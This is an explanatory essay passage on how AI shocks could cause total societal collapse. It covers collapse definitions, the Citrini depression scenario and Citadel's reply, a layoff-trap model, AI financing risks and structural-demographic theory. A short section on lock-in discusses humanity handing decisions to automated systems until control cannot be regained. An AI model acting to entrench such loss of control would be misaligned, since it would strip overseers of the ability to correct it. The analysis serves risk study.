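# Total collapse as a worst case of AI shocks: how it could happen and whether it could be reversed

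## What is meant by total collapse?

Total collapse is the failure of a society's economy, state and essential services together, with a large loss of social complexity. Archaeologists and historians developed most of the theory from ancient cases such as Rome and the Maya. The idea entered the debate on artificial intelligence because some writers fear an AI shock, a change that AI causes faster than wages, laws or institutions can adjust. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe several ways this might happen: automation could cause enough unemployment to destabilise whole economies, cyberattacks could cripple a country's financial system, and disinformation could leave democracies unable to make collective decisions. They also think that humanity would generally recover from such events. Other writers are less sure, and part of the disagreement arises because "collapse"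 can mean very different things.

### Definitions

The usual starting point is the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means roughly how many different parts a society has and how much organisation it needs to hold them together. A hunter-gatherer society has no more than a few dozen social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. When a society collapses, there are fewer specialised trades, regions exchange less, less information passes between the capital and the provinces, and the territory under one government shrinks.

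"Established" means that the society had maintained its level of complexity, or had been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, which fell apart too soon after its founding. "Rapid" means within a few decades; anything slower is decline. Tainter also treats collapse as primarily a political event, with economic ruin as a frequent consequence. An AI shock would more likely start in the labour market and reach the state later, so a definition suited to it has to include both the economy and the state.

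Critics have disputed this definition's requirement that collapse be rapid and its focus on the loss of hierarchy. The essay *How Civilizations Fall* describes many of Tainter's own cases as drawn-out disintegration that took centuries. *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, by researchers at the University of British Columbia, points out that if collapse is only a loss of hierarchy, it includes the breakup of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people are glad happened. Tainter does list the British, French and Spanish empires as possible cases, while noting that the governments at home survived. The researchers propose instead that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs.

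An industrial society that met one of the two tests would probably meet the other. Tainter regards collapse as a kind of economic adjustment and leaves open whether it is always a catastrophe, but he expects overwhelming loss of life wherever most people cannot produce their own food, as is the case in every rich country today. Total collapse therefore includes the loss of both complexity and the services that keep people alive.

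*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic or institutional capacities that sustain today's global civilisation. This more recent definition adds scale and duration but drops the requirement of speed. It gives no numerical threshold, and anyone who applies it must first say which functions matter, how to measure their loss and what would count as restoring them. The definition is therefore flexible, but two careful people could disagree about whether the same ruined country had collapsed.

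Tainter had a separate reason to expect any new collapse to be global. Ancient societies could collapse alone because their neighbours were simpler and weaker. Today complex states cover the world, so another state absorbs a failing country, foreign lenders support it, or its own people bear the burden of keeping it going. "Collapse, if and when it comes again, will this time be global," Tainter concluded. That seems too strong, because Somalia lost its central government in 1991, after the book appeared, and went without an effective one for about two decades while no neighbour absorbed it. The argument fits large, closely connected economies better, and AI may strengthen it because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, institutions relying on the same models and infrastructure could fail at the same time.

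### A ladder of severity

People use "collapse" to mean anything from a bad year on the stock market to the end of civilization, so it helps to rank the possibilities by severity.

| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | Output and employment shrink for some months | United States, 2001 |
| Depression | Output falls steeply and stays low for years | United States in the 1930s |
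| State failure | A government stops doing its work, while states elsewhere still function | Istanbul, 1918 |
| Collapse of a civilisation | Authority, trade and specialised work fail across a whole region | The Western Roman Empire |
| Collapse without recovery | The earlier functions, or equally good ones, never return | No worldwide case; Cahokia is a disputable regional one |

The third rung is much worse than the second because no working government is left to attempt a rescue. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, but the federal government still collected taxes, held elections and had the means to intervene. Tainter quotes the archaeologist Stanley Casson, who saw Istanbul in 1918 after Turkish authority had disintegrated. Electricity was intermittent, the water was unsafe, abandoned trams littered the roads, and corpses lay at street corners. Much of the police force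 had turned to banditry and lived by blackmailing residents. According to Casson, all this happened in only about three weeks, as officials abandoned their duties.

Casson also described Roman Britain, where the damage was much greater. Around the year 400, most of it was peaceful countryside with towns and villas. By 500, public safety was gone, and people had burnt, looted or abandoned most of the Roman cities. No functioning neighbouring state could restore the old order, because the rest of the western empire was failing too.

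There are only partial historical examples of the top rung. Cahokia, near present-day St Louis, had perhaps 40,000 inhabitants, including its outlying settlements. It declined after 1250, and no native society in the American Midwest reached a comparable level of complexity again. But Europeans arrived within a few centuries, so we can't know what would have happened without them. The region has large cities today, but whether that counts as recovery depends on whether we mean recovery of the place or of the people who built Cahokia.

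In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An AI shock that killed billions of people would not meet this definition if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Grey and Segerie similarly call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity never regains its full potential. In a footnote, they describe irrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely improbable, relying on a 2020 analysis by Rodriguez.

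### Temporary and permanent

After a temporary breakdown, a society eventually regains its earlier functions, even if that takes decades, but after a permanent collapse it never regains them or anything equally good. A society can recover without restoring the same institutions. For example, a country that rebuilt its food supply, courts and hospitals under a new constitution would have recovered.

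Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of disaster from the chance of coming back with a short formula. Let *p* be the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Let *Q* be the probability that, once it has happened, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of control over its own future. The probability of a permanent outcome that involves such a catastrophe is then

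*p* × (1 − *Q*).

They give no estimates, but hypothetical numbers show why *Q* matters. If *p* is 10 per cent and *Q* is 95 per cent, the risk of permanent loss is 0.5 per cent. If *Q* drops to 50 per cent, that risk rises tenfold to 5 per cent, even though the disaster itself is no more likely.

*Q* depends partly on whether the cause goes away. Droughts and epidemics end, but a technology that does people's work more cheaply than they can will still be there after the crash, unless the crash is severe enough to destroy the chip factories and data centres. If the technology survives, the society has to learn to live with it, which is slower than waiting for a cause to pass.

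It also matters whether a society can still repair itself. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if one spares knowledge, coordination and the means of reconstruction. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to whether a collapse will be permanent. A society that loses a large share of its people might keep its engineers, seed stocks and land registers, while one that loses few might have nobody who remembers how to run the grid by hand.

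Another question is whether the new state of affairs sustains itself. Some systems stay where a shock has pushed them even after the stress is gone, a property known as hysteresis. Istanbul's blackmailing policemen are a small-scale human example, since they had an income to lose if proper government returned. In Tainter's general account of life after collapse, petty states emerge in the old territory and fight for domination, often for a long time. Each of their rulers might prefer a small kingdom to a minor post in a restored larger one.

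Permanence is also very hard to observe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. The Hopewell societies of eastern North America, which built great earthworks and traded over long distances, had collapsed by about the year 400. Roughly five centuries of simpler life followed before the Mississippian societies, including Cahokia, developed more trade and larger monuments than the Hopewell had. An observer in the year 800 could have looked back on four hundred years without recovery and wrongly concluded that the collapse was permanent. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent therefore has to explain why recovery cannot happen, not just show that it has not happened for a long time.

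A temporary collapse can still be devastating for the people who live through it. If a country breaks down and takes 40 years to recover, someone who was 35 at the start will be 75 at the end, if still alive, and will have spent the rest of their working life in a broken country. For that person, the breakdown was effectively permanent. Ord's definition concerns the future of humanity as a whole and is not meant to measure how much people suffer along the way.

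### Collapse and lock-in

The formula above leaves out permanent outcomes that involve no catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for them. For example, people might stay numerous and well fed, with shops open and electricity working, while they hand more and more decisions to automated systems until they can no longer take back control of them.

A permanent collapse would be a case of lock-in, a state of the world that keeps itself in place for a very long time. In principle a state of ruin can lock in, but the lock-in that most worries writers on AI is an orderly one, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. A collapse differs in that it leaves too little order for people to rely on. Ord's definition covers both, since either could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

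Sienicki and Sienicki complain that public debate tends to group the collapse of states with the permanent loss of human control, although the two have different causes and leave different things intact. The confusion matters in practice because a remedy for one danger can make the other worse. Emergency powers and central control of food and electricity may be just what a society needs to get through a breakdown, but a would-be dictator would ask for the same powers.

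### Why AI could deliver such a shock now

The main reason is speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon has kept doubling at a roughly steady rate, and METR has seen no evidence of a slowdown. By comparison, parliaments usually pass one budget a year, and retraining a worker for a new occupation often takes longer than that. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.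 The pace may itself be rising, because AI now helps to build AI. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

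How much of this applies to ordinary jobs is disputed. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear success criteria, and models do worse when the work is messy. The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the growth rate as well. At a stricter success rate of 80 per cent, estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI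 measured in its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Naam's kind of evidence is more relevant to wages and tax revenue because most paid work is messy, though research inside two AI companies is still very different from accountancy or call-centre work.

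## Could AI cause an economic depression?

AI could cause a depression in two opposite ways. It might work so well that companies replace much of their staff and then have too few customers. Or it might earn much less than investors expected, leaving the companies that build it unable to repay their debts. Most of the public argument has been about the first, although the International Monetary Fund (IMF) spent the autumn of 2026 warning about the second.

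### If AI succeeds: the Citrini scenario

The best-known account of the first route is CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). The small investment research firm published the essay in February 2026 with Alap Shah, who had contributed the idea. It is written as a memo to investors, dated June 2028, looking back on two years of economic decline. CitriniResearch calls it a scenario, not a prediction, but some investors seem to have taken it seriously. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), the market dip that followed may have been the first caused in part by a self-published work of fiction.

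In the story, the trouble starts in the software industry. By the middle of 2026, AI coding tools are good enough that a company can consider writing its own version of software it rents. One customer uses this threat to renew its contract at a 30 per cent discount. Software suppliers also charge by the number of users, so customers that lay off 15 per cent of their staff cancel 15 per cent of their licences. The suppliers respond by laying off their own workers and spending the savings on AI. This seems to work at first. Profits rise, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, gets close to 8,000 in October 2026.

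In 2027 the damage spreads to companies that profit from their customers' impatience. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, compare prices across dozens of shops and delivery services, renegotiate subscriptions and avoid credit card fees. The commission estate agents charge home buyers in big cities falls from 2.5 to 3 per cent of the price to less than 1 per cent. Shoppers benefit, but many white-collar workers earned their living from the old inefficiencies.

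Most people who lose their jobs find worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and as more people like her start driving, existing drivers' pay falls too. Spending drops by more than employment because the layoffs hit people with high salaries. In the scenario, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Their savings let these people keep up appearances for two or three quarters, so the official figures show the problem late. By the second quarter of 2027, the United States is in recession.

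The losses then reach investment funds that had lent heavily to software companies, a business known as private credit. The funds had assumed that the companies' customers would renew their contracts every year. In September 2027 the software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and the loan's value falls to 58 cents on the dollar. The funds' investors cannot withdraw money for years, which should allow the funds to hold on through such losses. But much of the money comes from life insurers, and regulators require insurers to hold capital against risky assets. When regulators tighten those rules, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets when loan values are already falling, and markets crash in November 2027.

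In the scenario, the trouble then spreads to mortgages, on which Americans owe about $13 trillion. Unlike the risky borrowers of 2008, the borrowers now in difficulty made 20 per cent down payments and had excellent credit records. Their loans were sound when the banks made them, but repayment depended on salaries that no longer exist. By June 2028, home prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 per cent in a year and more people there are missing payments, although most borrowers across the country are still paying.

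The government reacts slowly. It gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings, and receipts are 12 per cent below forecast. The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, has fallen from 56 to 46 per cent in four years. Politicians are arguing over a tax on AI computing and payments to displaced workers, but have agreed on neither. The memo ends with unemployment at 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 down 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak.

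The memo describes a deep recession that might turn into a depression. Unemployment of 10.2 per cent is about as bad as the worst month after the 2008 financial crisis, and less than half the rate of 1933. The memo predicts worse if the mortgage market fails, with shares eventually losing about 57 per cent of their value, as they did in that crisis. The argument that this would become a depression depends on whether anything would stop it from getting worse.

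### "Ghost GDP" and the missing brake

CitriniResearch gives two reasons to think that nothing would. One is "Ghost GDP", the memo's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never becomes spending in the rest of the economy. For example, a cluster of chips in North Dakota might do the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. The accounts would record the work, but the chips would not spend money on lunch, rent or holidays as office workers do.

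The loop in the Citrini scenario also has "no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, the cause eventually corrects itself. If builders have put up too many houses, they stop, interest rates fall, and after a while it makes sense to build again. In the Citrini scenario, a company with falling sales buys *more* AI to cut costs. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen while its AI budget has quadrupled, so the AI industry can keep growing during a recession.

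In that example, the staff lose $30 million in wages. The AI supplier receives $15 million of this, and the company keeps the other $15 million as profit or passes it on to customers through lower prices. Total demand falls only if the recipients spend and invest less of the money than the staff would have. If the staff would have spent $27 million and the recipients spend and invest $20 million, demand falls by $7 million, far less than the lost wages. If the recipients invest the full $30 million in new data centres, demand does not fall.

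A self-reinforcing loop can also end on its own. Suppose that every $100 of lost wages reduces sales enough for companies to cut another $50 of wages, which leads to another $25, and so on. The total loss is $200, which is painful but finite. Losses grow without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before. CitriniResearch never estimates the size of the rounds, so its story assumes without showing that the loop wouldn't stop on its own.

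### The layoff trap

Companies may keep laying off workers even if every manager can see that layoffs destroy the demand all companies depend on. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) offers a mathematical model of why. In the model, a firm gets all the savings from its own layoffs but suffers only a small part of the lost sales. The rest is a demand externality, meaning that it falls on other firms and the firm causing it does not take it into account.

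The model has *N* identical firms in one industry. A worker costs *w* per task and AI does the same task for *c*, so each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. New work or benefits replace a share *η* of a laid-off worker's wage, and the worker loses the rest. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

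in sales. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder than the last, and a constant *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows. If a firm automates a fraction *α* of its tasks, the next one costs an extra *kα* to integrate.

The firms share the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates one more task loses only *ℓ*/*N* in revenue. It keeps going until the saving on the next task just covers the integration cost and its own small share of the lost sales, that is, until *s* = *kα* + *ℓ*/*N*. Each firm therefore automates

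*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms made the decision together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss *ℓ* and choose

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The first formula doesn't depend on what other firms do, so a firm makes more money by automating to this level even if its manager is certain that all its rivals will hold back. Foresight doesn't change this incentive, and neither does a meeting at which everyone agrees that the layoffs have gone too far.

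Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, *λ* = 0.5 and *η* = 0.3. The saving per task is then 0.7, and the lost sales come to 0.35. With *k* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Gain in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | Workers' income, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, or all firms deciding together | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
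| Two | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| Ten | 66.5% | 1.2% | 53% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 51% |

With very many firms, the owners end up with exactly the profit they had before AI arrived, while the workers lose almost half their income. Even the joint optimum of 35 per cent is best only for the owners, because workers still lose about a quarter of their income.

If there is no friction and automating each task costs the industry more in sales than it saves in wages, every firm replaces its whole workforce and loses money. With *λ* = 0.9 and no replacement income, for example, automating a task saves 0.7 in wages and costs 0.9 in sales. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

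Better AI makes the problem worse in this model. When AI produces more per task than a worker does, each firm automates more in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, but the gains cancel out because they all do it. Falling wages help a little by making workers less tempting to replace. But wages would have to fall almost to the cost of the AI before firms stopped wanting to replace people, and by then the workers would have very little to spend.

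### What would stop the excess automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also tested six policies, but only for whether each would reduce automation to the level that is best for the firms as a group. This test leaves out most of the reasons people support these policies.

| Policy | Does it remove the excess? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Partly | Workers who find good new jobs keep spending, so each layoff costs other firms less |
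| Universal basic income | No | People get the same payment however much a firm automates |
| Tax on profits | No | It takes the same share of any profit, so the most profitable choice stays the same |
| Shares in the firm for workers | Partly | Workers spend some of the profits in the industry, but the rest of that money still goes elsewhere |
| Voluntary agreements between firms | No | Each firm gains by breaking the agreement |
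| Tax on each automated task | Yes | The firm pays for the sales it costs everyone else |

In the example with ten firms, the right tax is 0.315 per automated task, or nearly a third of a worker's wage, and it cuts automation from 66.5 to 35 per cent. Even if the firms gave all their profits to their workers, they would still automate about 64 per cent. If five of the ten made a pact and kept to it, they would automate 52.5 per cent, and the other five would carry on as before.

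Retraining could help workers more than the verdict on it suggests. Suppose that better training and a strong job market raise the share of income that displaced workers get back from 30 to 80 per cent. The ten firms would then automate slightly more, 69 per cent, because each layoff does less damage to sales. But workers' total income would be 86 per cent of its old level instead of 53, which would be a great success for them even though some excess automation remains. Likewise, a basic income might keep people fed even if it did nothing to slow automation, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say themselves that they are not judging every design.

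The tax also has practical problems. The tax office would have to find out how many tasks each firm has automated, and firms could move the automated work abroad. If displaced workers later earned more than before, as has happened after some earlier technological changes, the correct policy would be a subsidy rather than a tax.

### Why the model contains no slump

The most important number in the example is *λ*. Its value of one half means that workers spend 50 per cent of their income on the products of a single industry, which is a high share. If they spend 5 per cent instead, the lost sales per task drop to 0.035, the joint optimum rises to 66.5 per cent, and even a very large number of firms overshoot it by only 3.5 percentage points. The overshoot is small because a laid-off call-centre worker mostly stops buying things unrelated to call centres.

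The trap is therefore strong only if the "industry" is something like half the economy. But at that scale, it matters what happens to the money the firms save. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, so that money leaves it. Apart from foreign trade, money can't leave a whole economy, so someone else in it receives the money and has to spend, invest or hold it.

Output does not fall in the basic model either. AI does each task as well as the worker did, so firms produce as much as before, and the drop in spending only lowers prices. Since no firm's decision depends on what its rivals do, weak sales never set off a second round of layoffs. The model shows that competition can push firms to automate more than is good for them, but it doesn't include the Citrini spiral or show an economy collapsing.

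Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that modelling a single industry understates the harm, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. They may be right, but a model of the whole economy would also have to include spending by owners, AI companies and the people who build data centres. When they assume that owners spend part of their profits within the industry, the excess automation shrinks but doesn't disappear. If owners spent half of their profits there, ten firms in the example would still automate about 64 per cent of tasks. So an economy could have too much automation and still have plenty of demand.

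### The Citadel reply

*The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citadel Securities, 2026) is the best-known reply to the Citrini essay, published two days after it by a large trading firm. It mainly objects to the idea of Ghost GDP. In the national accounts, everything an economy produces also appears as consumption, investment, government spending or exports minus imports. If measured output rises, at least one of these must rise too, so output cannot boom while total demand collapses.

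The objection is correct as a matter of accounting, and Ghost GDP in the strict sense cannot exist. But the crash could still happen. If the owners of AI leave their new profits idle, companies sell less, produce less and report lower output, and the accounts still balance. In fact, the economy in the Citrini scenario stops growing in 2027, and until then its demand comes from a huge investment boom. The disagreement is therefore about what the owners do with their profits.

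Citadel Securities argues that those who receive the profits from AI will mostly use the money. It accepts that people spend a smaller share of income from capital than from wages, but companies can also invest profits and governments can tax them. Lower production costs should reduce prices, so that everyone's income buys more. And people keep finding new things to want. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would cut the working week to 15 hours within a century. Productivity did rise, but people mostly chose to consume more and kept working.

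Citadel Securities also doubts that AI will spread as fast as it improves. Adoption of new technologies usually follows an S-curve: it starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the remaining users have less to gain. Adoption takes time because companies must reorganise their work, regulators get involved, and customers may not trust a machine. This is a good reason to expect delay, but knowing that adoption will follow an S-curve doesn't help much in predicting how fast it will rise or where it will level off. It could level off only after companies have automated half of all office work.

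Another limit is the cost of computing. If companies everywhere replace their staff with AI, they need far more chips and electricity, prices rise, and at some point a person is cheaper. Frank Flight, who wrote the reply, developed this point two months later in *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026). He argued that costs grow faster than the length of a task because an AI agent has to keep rereading its earlier work. His example was Uber, whose chief technology officer said in April that the company had already used up the AI budget he thought he would need. If that was the budget for the calendar year, Uber was spending at about 3.5 times the planned rate.

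But an AI agent can cost far less than the worker it replaces. In the Citrini scenario, an agent that costs $200 a month replaces a manager who earns $15,000 a month, so its price would have to rise 75-fold to match the manager's pay. That ratio is fictional, and real agents doing long tasks can cost far more than $200. Flight accepts that newer models need much less text to do the same reasoning, but says that harder tasks use up more than the amount saved. This may be true of the most advanced work, but routine tasks such as processing an insurance claim don't get harder as models improve. The computing limit seems strongest for difficult new work and weakest for the routine office work that companies would automate first.

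Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of human labour, no government response, almost no new investment to absorb the profits, and no limit on computing power. If all five are necessary, a depression caused by successful AI is very unlikely.

### How demand could fall anyway

Those conditions are stricter than a depression requires. A large enough shortfall in spending will cause one if it lasts several years. Machines had not replaced most of the Americans who were out of work in 1933.

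Successful AI could cause a depression only if people lost wages faster than those who profit found uses for the money, and if interest rate cuts could not make up for the lost spending. A laid-off manager cuts her spending within months, or at once if she has no savings. The profits from replacing her may sit in a company's bank account until somebody finds a project worth building, which can take years. Central banks usually respond to this kind of gap by cutting interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow and invest. That works less well if rates are already close to zero or if inflation prevents cuts.

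Debt makes this more likely. Lower prices help people whose pay is steady, but they don't shrink a mortgage. A family that owes $600,000 on its house and loses half its income will cut all its other spending before it loses the house. If enough families do the same, the businesses they used to buy from will struggle to pay their own debts. This part of the Citrini scenario holds up well against Citadel's objections because it only requires a large group of highly indebted people to lose income at the same time, which could happen well short of total automation.

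Governments could still fill the gap by sending people money. Citadel Securities expects democracies to do so. CitriniResearch notes that the United States accepted deficits of 15 per cent of GDP during the pandemic, but argues that everyone knew the pandemic would end. Lawmakers who disagree about whether AI caused the layoffs, and whether the jobs will come back, may take much longer to agree on a remedy. The two firms may disagree more about how quickly governments would act than about the technology.

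Automation could also make people poorer slowly, without a crash. *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, studies robots in an economy of overlapping generations. In models of this type, young people work and save, old people live on their savings, and those savings pay for the machines and buildings that the next generation uses. If automation cuts young people's wages, they save less, which leaves less to invest for the next generation.

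A made-up example shows how this can leave later generations poorer. Young workers earn 60 units and save a fifth of it, so the next generation starts with 12 units of capital. New machines then raise total output, but wages fall to 45 and savings to 9. The old own the machines and spend the gains on their retirement. The next generation has better technology but a quarter less capital, and if the loss of capital outweighs the better technology, it is poorer than its parents. The outcome changes if the owners save their gains, or if a government taxes them and gives the money to the young. Citadel's argument that profits will flow into investment therefore depends on who receives the profits and how long they plan to live on them.

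### If AI disappoints: circular financing and debt

According to Flight, the bigger problem for AI is that companies have to pay for data centres now, while the benefits may take decades to arrive. In February, Citadel Securities put AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2 per cent of American GDP. If the revenue comes too late, the companies and their lenders could fail even if the technology works.

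The IMF has become more worried about this during 2026. In April it noted that some AI companies relied increasingly on circular financing, but judged the effect on financial stability to be modest. By October it listed a fall in AI-related asset prices as one of three main risks to financial markets, along with cyberattacks and the rising cost of government borrowing. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) explains the Fund's reasoning and reports on 14 circular deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of share investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

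In a simple circular deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to buy $15 billion of chips. The chipmaker can then show investors a large order, and lenders are willing to finance the data centre that will hold the chips. Each company may look safe because of its contracts with the others, but much depends on the developer finding paying customers. If it does not, the chipmaker loses its investment and its order, and the lenders hold debt backed by a data centre full of chips that nobody wants to rent at the expected price.

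If all AI investment in the United States stopped overnight, the direct damage would probably be limited. The country would at first lose at most about 2 per cent of its output, and part of that loss would fall on foreign chip factories. That would be enough for a recession, but a depression would require the losses to spread until lenders also stopped lending to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

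Vamvakidis and Wu describe several ways this could happen. Pension funds and insurers have bought more assets that are hard to sell, and they rely on many of the same asset managers, so they might all have to sell at once. Private lending funds have promised money on demand, and borrowers would ask for it just when the funds were running short. In the IMF's test of a severe downturn, banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. A bank that falls below the requirement is not necessarily insolvent, but it usually lends less. Governments have high debts and inflation is rising again, so they have much less room to help than in past crises.

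Even so, the IMF does not forecast a depression. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports the Fund as saying that these risks need not threaten financial stability unless existing weaknesses amplify them. On the same day, the Fund raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 to 3.1 per cent. In November its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called enthusiasm for AI "way too high" but said she saw no major correction at that point, only "perhaps a little bit more", quoted in EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026).

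A depression caused by an AI bust would also be easier to reverse than one caused by AI's success. Lenders would eventually write off the bad loans, and people would still have skills that employers needed, though recovery from a financial crisis can take many years. After a crash like the one Citrini describes, AI would still be able to do the work of the people who had lost their jobs.

But the first kind of depression could lead to the second. After a bust, new owners could buy the data centres for a fraction of what they cost to build and rent them out cheaply. Citadel Securities expects the high price of computing to protect many workers, but that price would then fall just as companies were desperate to cut costs. Both kinds of depression would also cause losses at the same insurers and private lending funds, which would have less money to absorb the second round.

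## How could lost wages and concentrated wealth weaken institutions?

A deep depression caused by an AI shock would become a total collapse only if the government also stopped working, so lost wages and concentrated wealth would have to damage the state as well as the economy. Some writers expect this to happen through rebellion. Others expect governments to become stronger than ever but stop depending on the people they govern, which would lead to lock-in rather than collapse.

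### Too many aspirants, too few posts

Structural-demographic theory is an attempt to measure how close a society is to revolution or civil war. The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed it about 35 years ago, and Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, developed it further. Both separate slow pressures from sudden triggers, much as geologists do with earthquakes. Nobody can predict the event that starts an uprising, but pressures such as lagging wages build over decades and show up in statistics.

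Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe the version that Turchin applied to the United States. Its political stress index is the product of three pressures:

| Pressure | Formula | What makes it rise |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | (1/*w*) × share of people in cities × share aged 20 to 29 | Wages lag behind output, cities grow, or there are more young adults |
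| Elite mobilisation potential | (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*) | There are more elites, they earn less each, or there are fewer government posts |
| State fiscal distress | (debt/GDP) × (1 − *T*) | Government debt or distrust of the government grows |

Here *w* is the average wage and *ε* is the average elite income, both divided by GDP per head. Elites make up a share *e* of the population, the government employs a share *s*, and a share *T* trusts the government.

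Two more equations connect wages to elites. Elites divide whatever output the workers do not receive, so if a share *λ* of the population works, the average elite income is

*ε* = (1 − *wλ*)/*e*.

The elite share of the population changes at the rate

*μ*₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*,

where *μ*₀ and *w*₀ are constants. When relative wages fall below *w*₀, the growing surplus lifts more people into the elite. Eventually there are too many of them for the available money and posts, and they start to fight each other.

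Suppose half the population works, the relative wage falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and elites grow from 2 to 4 per cent of the population. The elites' share of output rises from 40 to 55 per cent, but their average income falls from 20 times GDP per head to just under 14. Mass mobilisation potential rises by a third and elite mobilisation potential nearly triples. If debt also rises from 60 to 90 per cent of GDP and distrust from 50 to 75 per cent, the whole index increases almost ninefold.

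If the elite share had stayed at 2 per cent, the same fall in wages would have left the product of the first two pressures about 3 per cent lower. Workers would be angrier, but each member of the elite would be richer and have less reason to fight. This fits Turchin and Korotayev's reading of history, in which competition within the elite matters most and poverty alone does not explain when crises start and end.

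An AI shock could raise the index even during a boom. If wages grew by 20 per cent while GDP per head doubled, the relative wage would fall by 40 per cent, even though workers could buy more than before. It is doubtful whether people would then revolt, and the formula cannot be used to predict this because it has no term for living standards.

AI would also affect the elite directly. Turchin, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, argues that AI will undermine stability far more than earlier technologies did because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise. He thinks recent law graduates are the most dangerous group in the United States. In the formula, AI would reduce the number of posts rather than increase the number of aspirants. A government that automated half its jobs would halve *s* and so double elite mobilisation potential.

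Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that signs of this problem are already visible, and puts underemployment among American graduates above 50 per cent even ten years after they finish college, which is a high estimate. But underemployed graduates did not necessarily hope for positions of power. More than a third of American adults have a degree, and most of them never expected to hold such a position. Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, rejects the diagnosis for the United States, although he accepts that a gap between graduates' expectations and their jobs has destabilised other countries, such as India in the 1970s and Egypt in the 2000s. He also points out that the idea is much older than Turchin's terms for it. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had already observed that discontented university graduates prepare revolutions, while people with only primary schooling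 take part in more frequent but less serious unrest.

### The evidence on inequality and unrest

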